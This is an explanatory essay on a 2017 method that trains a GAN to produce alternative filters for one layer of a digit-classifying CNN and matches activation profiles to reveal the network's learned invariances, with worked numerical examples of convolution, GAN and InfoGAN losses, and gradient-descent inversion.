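# Finding the invariances of a trained convolutional network by matching activation profiles

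## Convolutional networks, invariance and the inversion of a layer

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model, used mostly for images, made of a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of learned numbers, called weights, over the output of the layer before it. An invariance is a change to the input that does not affect the output. For example, a network that names handwritten digits gives the same answer for many different drawings of a 7. Engineers build some invariances into a network. Others arise during training, with no record of them except the thousands of weights that produce them.

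Kilcher, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2017), in *Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN*, asked which invariances a CNN has learned from a classification task, and how to extract them and describe them with parameters that control the size of each change. Their method trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce alternative filters for one layer of the trained network. A vector called the latent code determines which set of filters it produces. The method then changes the code and, starting from a real image, searches for a new image that gives the same activations with the new filters as the original image gave with the old ones.

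### From pixels to activations

To a computer a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A convolutional layer holds a number of filters, which are much smaller grids of numbers, the weights. The layer lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* works through this case:

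| Image | Filter | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 0 1 | 19 25 |
| 3 4 5 | 2 3 | 37 43 |
| 6 7 8 | | |

At the upper left the filter covers the pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. The output grid is a feature map, and the numbers in it are activations. A real layer has many filters and makes one map with each, and the filters of the next layer span all of those maps at once. (Strictly the operation is a cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first. For learned filters the distinction makes no difference.)

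A more useful filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. It subtracts the value of the pixel to the right from each pixel's value, so it gives 0 wherever the image is uniform. If 1 is white and 0 is black, the filter turns the row of pixels 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, with a 1 where white changes to black and a −1 where black changes to white.

Two more operations usually follow. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block. With blocks of two, and ignoring the odd number at the end, the row shrinks to 1 0 0. Both operations discard information. After ReLU, the right-hand edge of the black band has the same value as blank paper in this map, and after pooling, the map no longer shows which of two neighbouring positions the left-hand edge had.

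A layer can learn its weights instead of having them set by hand. In the same chapter, a layer starts with two random weights and compares its output with the edge map above. It then reduces the squared error by gradient descent, which calculates how steeply the error rises or falls with each adjustable number and changes that number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After ten rounds, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that produced the map.

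### Layer invariance, class invariance and equivariance

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. Let f be a network, or part of one, and g a transformation such as a rotation. Then f is equivariant to g if f(gx) = g f(x) for every image x, so transforming the image has the same result as transforming the output in the corresponding way. It is invariant to g if f(gx) = f(x), the special case where g does nothing to the output.

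These definitions assume a group of transformations, roughly a family in which any two members combine into another member and each has an inverse. Rotations form a group, but thickenings of a pen stroke do not obviously form one, so it is useful to have definitions that need only one image x and one altered version of it, x′. The unmodified network is the trained network with its own filters in every layer. The change from x to x′ is a layer invariance if it leaves all the activations of a given layer of that network the same, and a class invariance if it leaves the network's predicted class the same.

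Thickening the stroke of a 7 moves its edges outwards and changes the early feature maps, so it is not a layer invariance at an early layer. It is still a class invariance if the network still classifies the image as a 7. Shifting the original digit two pixels to the right also shifts the maps of the first convolution by two pixels. This is equivariance, and it too changes the activations at fixed positions.

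Layer invariance is a stronger property than invariance of the whole network. Kvinge and colleagues prove that if the early part of a network is invariant then so is the whole, since the later layers receive identical inputs for both images. They also prove that the whole can be invariant when neither part is. The first result requires exact equality, which they find trained networks do not generally reach, and near-equality does not guarantee that the whole network is invariant. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) describes experiments in which noise too faint to see changed an image's classification to any class the experimenters chose.

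### Where a classifier's invariances come from

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take 256 to the power 784 forms, and a digit classifier has ten possible outputs. Kilcher and colleagues point out that a function from such a large space to such a small set of labels must be invariant to many changes, but the sizes alone don't determine which ones. A network that sorted digits by total quantity of ink would be invariant to many changes and still be useless as a classifier, and Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can score as more invariant than trained ones. A good classifier has to ignore slant and handwriting while still responding to the small stroke that separates one digit from another.

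The standard architecture supplies only one invariance, to translation, and only approximately. Because the layer applies the same weights everywhere, a pattern that moves produces the same activations in a new place, a property called equivariance. Pooling then turns some of this equivariance into invariance. In the row of eight pixels, moving the black band one pixel to the left leaves the pooled output at 1 0 0, but moving it one pixel to the right changes the output to 0 1 0, because the edge has crossed into the next block. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, note that even architectures designed to be equivariant often fall short of it in practice, partly because images are defined on finite grids.

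There is no comparable technique for most other changes. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, saw no obvious way to extend weight-sharing and pooling to large rotations in depth or complicated changes of lighting, so a network has to learn to tolerate these from the data.

Training can make a network's layers partly invariant. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier of moderate depth, on small colour photographs and compared its activations before and after slight random rotations, shifts and rescalings. On their invariance score, where identical activations would earn 1, the shallow layers scored about 0.11 and the deepest about 0.34. Equivariance fell with depth, from about 0.95. When they added the same kinds of change to the training images, the deepest layer scored about 0.41 for invariance, against 0.28 for a comparison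 network trained without them. Even 0.41 is far from exact layer invariance, given how mild the distortions were. It is less clear how training produces this partial invariance. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks trained on transformed images become invariant by learning equivariant layers, the way a designer would build invariance in, and found that they mostly do not.

### The limits of testing a list of changes

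The usual way to find a network's invariances is to pick a transformation and test it. Goodfellow and colleagues devised a test that works on one unit (a single activation) at a time. It sets a threshold so that the unit "fires" on about 1% of random inputs, then collects inputs that drive the unit close to its maximum. It transforms those inputs by various amounts and counts how often the unit still fires. The invariance score is that rate divided by the rate for random inputs, which keeps a unit that fires at everything from scoring as invariant. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. With a base rate of 1%, a score of 19.3 means that the better units still fired on about a fifth of the transformed inputs.

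According to Lin and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi fitted a linear map in 2015 from the activations of original images to those of transformed images, and identified the features that the map left roughly unchanged as invariant.

Both methods require the experimenter to supply the transformation. A score for rotation is computed only from rotated images, so it cannot show whether the network ignores, for example, the crossbar that some people put on a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using neighbouring video frames to obtain rotations in depth that would be awkward to synthesise, but someone still had to decide to film a rotation. The newer score from Lin and colleagues does not need a mathematical description of the transformation, but it still compares an image with a transformed copy that the experimenter provides. Testing more transformations helps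 only with changes that somebody has thought of, and an image of 784 pixels can change in 784 independent directions.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, give direct evidence that a list of transformations chosen in advance can miss invariances. They studied 77 output units of a ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, that had been trained to resist misleading noise. For each unit, they took an image that excited it strongly, then used an evolutionary search to find images that differed from it as much as possible in their pixels but kept the unit's response high. These images were further from the original than any produced by rotation, translation or scaling, and they changed the response much less than the most extreme of those transformations did. Many of the differences were in brightness and contrast. When the search maximised distance in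 a deep layer's activations instead of in pixels, it tended to find changes of viewpoint or several copies of the object.

The response still fell by 34% on average, so these are tolerances rather than exact invariances, and they belong to single output units. But the search found large changes that the standard list would have missed, without anyone having to specify them in advance.

### Searching for the image

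An open search of this kind needs a target, which can be a set of activations at a chosen layer. The pre-image of those activations is the set of all inputs that produce them, though people also use the word for any single member of the set. If the activations came from an image x, every other member of the set differs from x by a layer invariance, even if that invariance has no name.

Even the output of the small convolution above has a large pre-image. The upper-left pixel is only multiplied by the weight 0, so it can take any value without changing the output. Raising the middle pixel of the top row from 1 to 3 and lowering the first pixel of the second row from 3 to 2 also leaves the output at 19, 25, 37 and 43, because the two effects cancel. The image has nine pixels but the output gives only four equations, so there are five independent ways to change the image without changing the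 output.

No one can solve a deep network's equations by hand, but gradient descent can search for a solution. It adjusts the image's pixels while the weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. The procedure runs an image forward through the network and measures the squared difference between its activations and the target ones. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation used in training, then gives the slope of that error with respect to every pixel. The procedure changes each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the cycle. Mahendran and Vedaldi find pre-images this way, with an added penalty that favours natural-looking images.

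A single position of the filter shows how such a search behaves. The pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4 under the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 19. If the target is 20, gradient descent moves each pixel in proportion to its weight and settles at about 0, 1.07, 3.14 and 4.21. Raising only the second pixel, to 2, would also give 20, but gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its start. The first pixel has a weight of 0, so it keeps its starting value.

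Williams (1986) introduced the technique in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* by running a small spelling-to-sound network backwards to produce spellings. According to *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999), Linden and Kindermann (1989) rediscovered it independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. Linden and Kindermann warned that the result is not unique and depends on the starting point.

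Kilcher and colleagues use that dependence by starting the descent from the original image, so the result is likely to be a small alteration of it. Ordinary inversion uses the same filters to record the target activations and to search for a match, so an exact match is a layer invariance by definition (later authors call such an image a metamer). The 2017 method records the target with one set of filters and searches with another, so it needs alternative filters that still perform the layer's function.

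## A generator that produces alternative filters for one layer

A layer's activations depend on both its input and its filters, so a change to one can sometimes cancel a change to the other. If the alternative filters are transformed versions of the network's own, the input that restores the original activations may be a transformed version of the original input. Kilcher and colleagues therefore use alternative filters to look for invariances of images.

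### Transformed filters and transformed inputs

The filter with rows 0 1 and 2 3, applied to pixels with rows 0 1 and 3 4, gives 19. Rotating the filter a quarter-turn clockwise changes its rows to 2 0 and 3 1, and the result on the same pixels becomes 2×0 + 0×1 + 3×3 + 1×4 = 13. Rotating the pixels the same way changes their rows to 3 0 and 4 1, and the rotated filter then gives 2×3 + 0×0 + 3×4 + 1×1 = 19 again.

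Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, write the general rule as ⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩. Here I is an image, t is a template (which acts as a filter), g is a transformation with inverse g⁻¹, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Transforming the image therefore has the same effect on the sum as applying the inverse transformation to the template. The rule is exact if g only moves pixels around, as a quarter-turn does. For transformations that also change the overall size of the numbers, such as stretching, the image and template must also be normalised to divide out their sizes.

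Rotating a whole image and the filter together also moves the outputs. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) shows that convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same map as convolving the original image with the inversely rotated filter and then rotating the result. For the 3 by 3 image with pixels 0 to 8, rotating both the image and the filter clockwise changes the output rows from 19 25 and 37 43 to 37 19 and 43 25. The four activations have the same values, but each is in a new position. The 2017 method compares activations position by position, so it would not accept the rotated image as an exact match.

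Hoogeboom, Peters and colleagues (2018) point out in *HexaConv* that a fixed filter's response to a rotated image cannot in general be calculated from its response to the original. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) measured how well the two responses determine each other for a Sobel filter, a standard detector of edges in one direction. They ran all 65,536 possible two-tone images of 4 by 4 pixels through the filter and simplified the outputs to a few levels. A score of 1 means that the outputs before and after a rotation determine each other completely. A half-turn scored 1, because it only reverses the sign of the response, while a quarter-turn scored 0.195.

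Cohen and Welling's group convolution supplies the missing information by applying several transformed copies of each filter. Hoogeboom and colleagues tested it on aerial photographs, where the correct label does not depend on orientation. Using four rotated copies of each filter reduced the error from 19.3% to 10.7%, with about the same number of learned weights. But a square pixel grid allows only quarter-turns, reflections and whole-pixel shifts without interpolation. There is also no formula for the filter that corresponds to a different handwriting style. Kilcher and colleagues wanted a generator to learn such filters from the network itself.

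There is some evidence that trained networks contain families of transformed filters that nobody designed. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. They found ten rotated copies of one curve detector, copies of other detectors in different sizes and hues, and mirror-image pairs. Some families were less geometrical, such as detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog's head. In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat (2016) proved that a layer acts as a convolution over a larger group than translations if the symmetries of successive layers nest inside one another in a particular way. He also notes that general networks need not meet this condition, except for translations.

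These findings make it plausible that a layer's weights have a structure that a generator could learn. They do not show that a transformed layer could replace the original, because the copies that Olah and colleagues found are all in the same layer, and each does a different job there.

Depth adds a further difficulty because fourth-layer filters act on the maps from the third layer, so a change to the filters is undone by a change in those maps. In a network built from group convolutions, for example, rotating a second-layer filter means rotating its grids and cycling through the channels for different orientations. A change to a deep filter might therefore correspond to a complicated change in the image, which is what Kilcher and colleagues hoped to find. There might also be no corresponding change in the image, if no image produces the required maps.

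### Training a generator against a discriminator

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks with opposed objectives. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a way to produce new samples that resemble those in a dataset. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into a sample G(z), for example an image. The discriminator D takes a sample s and outputs D(s), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that s came from the real data. Training looks for

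min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(s)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first E is an average over real samples s, the second E is an average over random vectors z, and log is the natural logarithm. Both terms are at most zero, and V reaches zero only if D outputs 1 for every real sample and 0 for every generated one. Training adjusts D to raise V and adjusts G to lower it. G affects only the second term, which falls when D gives the generated samples a higher probability of being real.

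For a fixed generator, the best D outputs p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_g(s)), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of s among real and generated samples. If a sample is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data, the best output is 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against this best D, the lowest possible V is −log 4, or about −1.39. The generator reaches that value only if p_g equals p_data, and then D outputs ½ for every sample. The proof lets G and D be any functions. Actual networks may fall short of this optimum because they have a limited size and train in small alternating steps.

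### Comparing activations instead of filters

Kilcher and colleagues decided against using the network's own filters as the real samples because one layer has far too few of them. A layer of a small digit classifier might hold several dozen filters, and a generator trained on so few would learn to copy them. The method also eventually needs each sample to be a complete set of filters for the layer, and the trained network provides only one such set.

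Kilcher and colleagues therefore gave D the activations that the filters produce. Let r(x) be the output of the chosen layer for image x in the unmodified network. The activation profile a(x|z) is the same layer's output for x when the generated filters G(z) replace the trained ones. The layers below are unchanged. For D, r(x) is a real sample and a(x|z) is a generated one. Every image in the dataset now supplies a real sample, and MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset they used, has 60,000 training images.

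D receives activations but never the filters that produce them, so G can produce filters that look nothing like the originals, provided that their activations are hard to distinguish from real ones. Backpropagation carries the gradient of D's output back through the convolution to the generated filters, and from there to G's weights. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Making the code matter

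These two networks are not enough, because G could satisfy D by producing the layer's real filters for every z. The search would then have no alternative filters to use.

Kilcher and colleagues prevent this with a technique from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*. Chen and colleagues divide the generator's input into a latent code c, which should control meaningful features of the output, and ordinary noise. They then add a term that increases the mutual information between the code and the generated sample s:

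I(c; s) = H(c) − H(c|s).

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures how uncertain its value is. If the code takes the value k with probability p_k, its entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k, so a fair choice between two values has entropy log 2, or about 0.69. H(c|s) is the average uncertainty that remains once the sample is known. If the sample determines the code, H(c|s) is zero and the mutual information equals H(c). The mutual information is zero only if the code and the sample are independent, as they would be for a generator that ignored its code.

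Calculating H(c|s) requires the true probability of each code given a sample, which is usually out of reach. Chen and colleagues train a third network, Q, to estimate it. They write Q(c|s) for the probability that Q assigns to code c given sample s, and use

L(G, Q) = E[log Q(c|s)] + H(c),

where the average is over codes and the samples generated from them. An inaccurate Q can only lower the average log probability of the codes actually used, so L never exceeds the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information when Q is exact. The full InfoGAN objective is

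min over G and Q, max over D, of V(D, G) − λL(G, Q),

where the number λ sets the weight of the second term.

Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a code of ten equally likely values. L quickly rose to its maximum, the code's entropy of log 10, or about 2.30. An ordinary GAN with the same kind of Q attached, but no reward for using the code, showed little mutual information between the code and the generated images. A generator can evidently ignore part of its input if the objective doesn't reward using it.

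The 2017 method uses the whole vector z as the code, with no separate noise, and Q has to recover z from a(x|z). Kilcher and colleagues measure Q's error as ‖z − Q(a(x|z))‖², the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of z and those of Q's output.

They derive this squared error by modelling the codes as independent Gaussian variables. Suppose that Q's output is the centre of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over possible codes, with the same fixed spread σ in every coordinate. The log probability density of the true code is then

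log Q(z|a) = −‖z − Q(a)‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

Since H(z) is constant too, maximising L is the same as minimising the squared error, and λ can absorb the factor 1/(2σ²). Only Q's estimate has to be Gaussian, so the codes can follow another distribution. Chen and colleagues drew their continuous codes uniformly, mostly between −1 and 1, but used a Gaussian for Q and let Q output the spread as well.

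If the activations carry no information about the code z, Q minimizes its expected squared error by always outputting the average code. For a code of d independent coordinates, each with variance 1, that error is d. A lower expected error means that the activations carry some information about z.

### One round of training

The three networks train together while the classifier stays fixed. Each round has five steps:

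1. Draw m random codes, and m images from the dataset.
2. Run each code z through G to obtain a set of filters G(z).
3. Pair each image x with one of the codes. Run the image through the lower layers of the classifier, and then through the chosen layer twice, with the real filters to obtain r(x) and with G(z) to obtain a(x|z).
4. Run D on both outputs, and Q on a(x|z).
5. Update D, then G, then Q, each by a gradient step on its own loss.

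Averaged over the m pairs, the three losses are:

- D: raise log D(r(x)) + log(1 − D(a(x|z))).
- G: lower log(1 − D(a(x|z))) + λ‖z − Q(a(x|z))‖².
- Q: lower λ‖z − Q(a(x|z))‖².

In an example with λ = 1 and the two-coordinate code (0.5, −1), D outputs 0.8 for the real activations and 0.3 for the generated ones, and Q outputs (0.4, −0.6). D's objective is log 0.8 + log 0.7, or about −0.58. Q's squared error is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. G's loss is log 0.7 + 0.17, or about −0.19. If a change to the filters raised D's output for the generated activations to 0.5 without affecting Q, G's loss would fall to about −0.52. G can also lower its loss by making the code easier for Q to recover from the activations, since G's loss includes Q's error.

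Kilcher and colleagues followed InfoGAN in having D and Q share all their layers except the last. They kept the original form of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), although Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that it gives G a weak gradient early in training, when D classifies generated samples as fake with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximizing log D for the generated samples instead.

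The 2017 paper does not give the generator's layers, the length of the code or the value of λ. The missing λ matters most, because it can affect what a code represents. Using the same set of chair images, Chen and colleagues set λ to 10 to obtain a continuous code that rotated the chair and to 0.05 to obtain one that changed the chair's width.

### What the losses guarantee

D receives one set of activations at a time, without the code or the image that produced it. The proof about the optimum therefore applies to all the generated activations taken together. Let p_z be the distribution of activations over all images when the layer uses the filters G(z), let p_gen be the average of p_z over all codes, and let p_real be the distribution in the unmodified network. The adversarial part of the objective is at its optimum if p_gen equals p_real, which does not require any individual p_z to resemble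 p_real.

A very small layer shows the difference. Suppose each image has two pixels, where the first is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the second is always 1. The real filter has the weights 1 and 0, so it copies the first pixel, and the real activations are also 0 or 1 with equal chance. The table compares three generators, each with two equally likely codes, A and B, whose values are −1 and 1.

| Weights for A | Weights for B | Activations under A | Activations under B | Lowest squared error for Q |
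|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 or 1, equal chance | 0 or 1, equal chance | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | always 0 | always 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 or 1, equal chance | 0 or 1, equal chance | 1 |

In every row, the mixture of activations is half zeros and half ones, as in the real layer, so the best D always outputs ½ and the first term of G's loss is log ½, about −0.69. The rows differ only in the second term. The generator in the first row copies the real filter, so Q can only output the average code, 0, and G's total loss is −0.69 + λ. In the second row, Q can recover the code from the activation, and G's loss is −0.69, the lowest possible. But neither filter in that row responds to the image. With weights 0 and 0, no image produces an activation of 1.

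The total loss is therefore lower for this outcome than for a perfect copy of the layer, and the reason is general. The mutual information between code and activations equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_z from p_gen, averaged over codes. This divergence is the average of log(p_z(a) / p_gen(a)) over activations a drawn from p_z, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When the mixture is perfect, p_gen is p_real, so the mutual information is the average divergence of the individual filter sets from the real layer. In the second row, this divergence is log 2 for each code. If every code gave the real distribution, the divergence would be zero and Q could not predict the code from the activations better than chance.

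In InfoGAN's MNIST experiment, which combined a ten-way code with two continuous ones, each value of the ten-way code produced mostly one digit, so using the code as a label classified real digits with 5% error. Images from a single value were therefore unlike the dataset as a whole, although the ten values together covered all ten digits. Chen and colleagues wanted this result because they were looking for a code that separated kinds of image. A filter generator that divided up the real activations in the same way would produce ten specialised layers, none of which could replace the original.

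The division need not be so crude, however. A real layer outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers for each image, and a generator could signal the code by changing a few of them slightly but consistently while leaving the rest nearly as they were. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how reliably two distributions can be told apart, and even a tiny change can make them completely distinguishable. The filters Kilcher and colleagues obtained may therefore have been close substitutes for the real ones, but the losses alone are not enough to show this.

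The third row of the table shows another gap. The weights −1 and 1 turn an activation of 0 into 1 and an activation of 1 into 0. Each code on its own has exactly the real distribution, but under code B each image gets the other image's activation. D cannot detect the swap because its input doesn't identify the image. If the two images belonged to different classes, the layers above would misclassify both.

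This reversing filter also shows how a transformed input can undo a transformed filter, since flipping the first pixel between 0 and 1 restores the original activation. The method depends on this relation, but the losses don't favour the reversing filter over a copy of the real one. The same is true of any transformation that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. If a code's filters had the effect of slanting every digit by ten degrees, Q could recover the code only to the extent that the slanted digits, as a population, differed from the originals. Rewarding recoverable codes therefore favours changes that move images away from the usual distribution, while D limits only how far the codes do so on average.

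None of the three losses uses class labels either. In *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, Deutsch (2018) trained a generator to balance the accuracy and diversity of the network weights it produced, so those weights had to perform the task. Kilcher and colleagues left classification out of their generator's training and tested accuracy afterwards.

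## Finding the input that restores the activations

The generator can produce a set of filters for any code, but filters are hard to interpret by eye. Kilcher and colleagues therefore look for a change to the image that cancels each change to the filters.

### The activation profile and the matching objective

Let h(x) be the output of the trained layers below the chosen one. The activation profile of x for the code z is

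a(x|z) = Conv(h(x), G(z)),

the convolution of h(x) with the generated filters. The formula contains only a convolution, and Kilcher and colleagues do not say whether a ReLU follows it before the comparison. This affects which images count as matches, because ReLU turns every negative activation into the same zero.

For a new code z_k, the matched input is

x′_k = argmin over x′ of ‖a(x′|z_k) − a(x|z)‖² + Ψ(x′),

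where argmin means the image x′ that makes the expression smallest. The first term adds up the squared differences between the two profiles, activation by activation. The second, Ψ, is a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural.

The two profiles use different filters, G(z_k) for the candidate image and G(z) for the original. Ordinary inversion, as in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), keeps the filters fixed, so at least one exact match, the original image, always exists, even if the descent fails to find one. In the 2017 method, the original image generally stops matching as soon as the code changes, and there may be no exact match.

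Mahendran and Vedaldi get a variety of images by repeating the search from random noise, and all of these images approximately solve the same equation. Kilcher and colleagues instead start every search from x and change the equation.

### Building the grid

To display the results, Kilcher and colleagues pick two coordinates of the code at random and vary both over a small range, whose size they call ξ. The other coordinates stay fixed. For example, if the two chosen coordinates of z are 0.7 and −1.2 and ξ is 0.1, a five-by-five grid could use the values 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 for the first and −1.3, −1.25, −1.2, −1.15 and −1.1 for the second. Gradient descent runs separately for each of the 25 codes, starting from x each time, and the resulting image goes into the corresponding cell. In the centre cell the code is unchanged, so x already matches it exactly and only the penalty can change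 the image.

The printed formula for this grid probably gives offsets to be added to z. Read literally, it lets both coordinates run from −ξ to ξ, which centres the grid on zero, but the accompanying text says that the grid surrounds z. With the numbers above, both coordinates would run from −0.1 to 0.1, and the grid would not include z. If the codes come from a standard Gaussian distribution, both coordinates of z fall within 0.1 of zero less than 1% of the time. The version that Kilcher and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, has the same formula, but the captions in both versions say that the middle sample of each grid represents the original image, which fits the text.

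A grid shows only a two-dimensional slice of the possible codes. A code with ten coordinates has 45 pairs of coordinates, and a different pair could produce changes that look different. The 2017 paper does not give the value of ξ, the step size of the descent or its stopping rule.

### A match with two pixels

A two-pixel image and a layer with one filter are enough to show how the search works. Let the image be x = (1, 1), and let the filter change from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). The old filter gives 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, which is the target. The new filter gives 1×1 + 0.5×1 = 1.5, so the activation is too high by 0.5.

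Without a penalty, the objective is (x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1)². Its gradient is twice the mismatch times the new filter. At the start, this gradient is 2 × 0.5 × (1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5). One step of size 0.4 subtracts 0.4 from the first pixel and 0.2 from the second, which gives (0.6, 0.8). Since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, this image matches exactly and the descent stops.

The step size of 0.4 happens to reach the answer in one step. A step size of 0.1 would approach the same image, reducing the mismatch by a quarter each time and leaving about 0.03 after ten steps. With a step size above 0.8, each step would overshoot by more than the last and the descent would diverge.

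Many other images also match, including (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the starting point determines which one the descent finds. From (0, 1), for example, the same step of 0.4 leads to (0.4, 1.2). Every gradient is a multiple of the new filter, so the image can move only along the direction (1, 0.5). The combination x₁ − 2x₂, which measures position at right angles to that direction, therefore stays constant. When the descent starts from x, this combination stays at −1, and the descent ends at the matching image closest to x, at a distance of about 0.45. By comparison, (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 and (0, 2) at about 1.41.

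Kilcher and colleagues expect the same of the full network. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, give conditions under which this holds. They study gradient descent on a model's weights, but the mathematics is the same when it adjusts pixels instead. For linear problems with many exact solutions, they show that gradient descent with a small enough step converges to the solution nearest its starting point.

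The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear problems. Let α and β be lower and upper bounds on how strongly any combination of activations responds to changes in the image. If α is above zero throughout a large enough neighbourhood of the starting image, and the responses do not vary too much there, gradient descent finds an exact match. This match is at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest one. For a layer that is a hundred times more responsive in some directions than in others, the bound allows a match 400 times as far away as the nearest. The condition on α fails whenever the layer has more activations than the image has pixels.

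Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also prove a lower limit on the distance. As long as β bounds the response throughout the region searched, no exact match can be closer to x than the starting mismatch divided by β. In the two-pixel example, β is the length of the filter, about 1.12, so the limit is 0.5/1.12, or about 0.45, which is exactly the distance that the descent covered. So if the new code changes the profile of x, an exact match requires some change to the image, visible or not, and the generator's training rewards codes that change the profiles.

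### What happens for small changes of the code

If the code changes only slightly, calculus gives an approximate formula for the matched input. Let J_x be the table of derivatives of the profile with respect to the image, with a row for each activation and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which one activation changes with one pixel. Let J_z be the same kind of table for the code, with a column for each of its coordinates. If the code changes by dz and the image by dx, the new profile is approximately

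a(x + dx | z + dz) ≈ a(x|z) + J_x dx + J_z dz.

The search asks for the new profile to equal the old one, so the last two terms have to cancel:

J_x dx = −J_z dz.

To apply this to the two pixels, let the code be a single number z and the filter be (1, z), so that z changes from 0 to 0.5. The profile is x₁ + zx₂. At the start, J_x is (1, 0) and J_z is x₂, which is 1. The equation becomes dx₁ = −dz and leaves dx₂ free, so the shortest solution lowers the first pixel by dz and doesn't change the second. For dz = 0.1 this predicts (0.9, 1), and gradient descent ends at about (0.901, 0.990). For dz = 0.5 it predicts (0.5, 1), but gradient descent reached (0.6, 0.8), so the approximation is rough for a change this large.

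When many solutions exist, the descent picks approximately the shortest, and this dx is proportional to dz. Doubling a small change to the code doubles the change to the image, and reversing one reverses the other. Changing two coordinates of the code together adds their separate effects. Near its centre, the grid is therefore approximately

x + su + tv,

where s and t are the distances moved along the two code coordinates, and u and v are two fixed patterns of brightening and darkening. However many cells it has, a grid over a very small range contains little more information than these two patterns.

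The penalty changes the formula but not the conclusion. Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, give a general rule for how the solution of a minimisation moves when one of its parameters changes. Here the solution is the matched image and the parameter is the code, so the rule becomes

dx′ = −H⁻¹M dz.

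H holds the second derivatives of the whole objective with respect to pairs of pixels, and M holds those with respect to one pixel and one code coordinate. H must have an inverse, which roughly means the objective curves upwards in every direction around the solution. H has no inverse in the two-pixel example, because moving along the line of matching images leaves the objective at zero. Adding a penalty that curves upwards along that line makes the solution stable, and the matched image then changes smoothly with the code.

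A grid can be less smooth than these formulas suggest for two reasons. First, ReLU makes the derivatives change suddenly. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of image space, with a different linear rule in each. A matched image that crosses a boundary between regions can start to move in a new direction, which would appear in the grid as a bend. Second, the objective can have several minima, and Gould and colleagues warn that a calculation may jump from one to another. Kilcher and colleagues run a separate descent for each cell, so neighbouring cells could end in different minima and differ abruptly.

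Otherwise, a smooth generator and a stable solution guarantee a smooth grid over a small enough range. The derivation does not use the network's training, its class labels or any invariance, so a layer with random weights could produce a smooth grid too. Continuity therefore does not test the method, although Kilcher and colleagues write that they expect the grid to show "sensible continuous transformations" if the method works. Only the content of the patterns u and v could be informative.

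The same equation also gives the response of the old filters to the matched image. With the code held at z, changing the image by dx changes the profile by J_x dx, which equals −J_z dz. To first order, then, an exactly matched image produces different activations from x under G(z), unless the change of code had no effect on the profile.

### When no image matches exactly

Each activation in the target profile gives one equation, and each pixel of x′ is one unknown. A layer with 32 feature maps of 7 by 7 would give 1,568 equations for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and in general no choice of pixel values satisfies them all. Kilcher and colleagues do not say how many maps their layers have, so it is unclear whether their equations outnumber the pixels.

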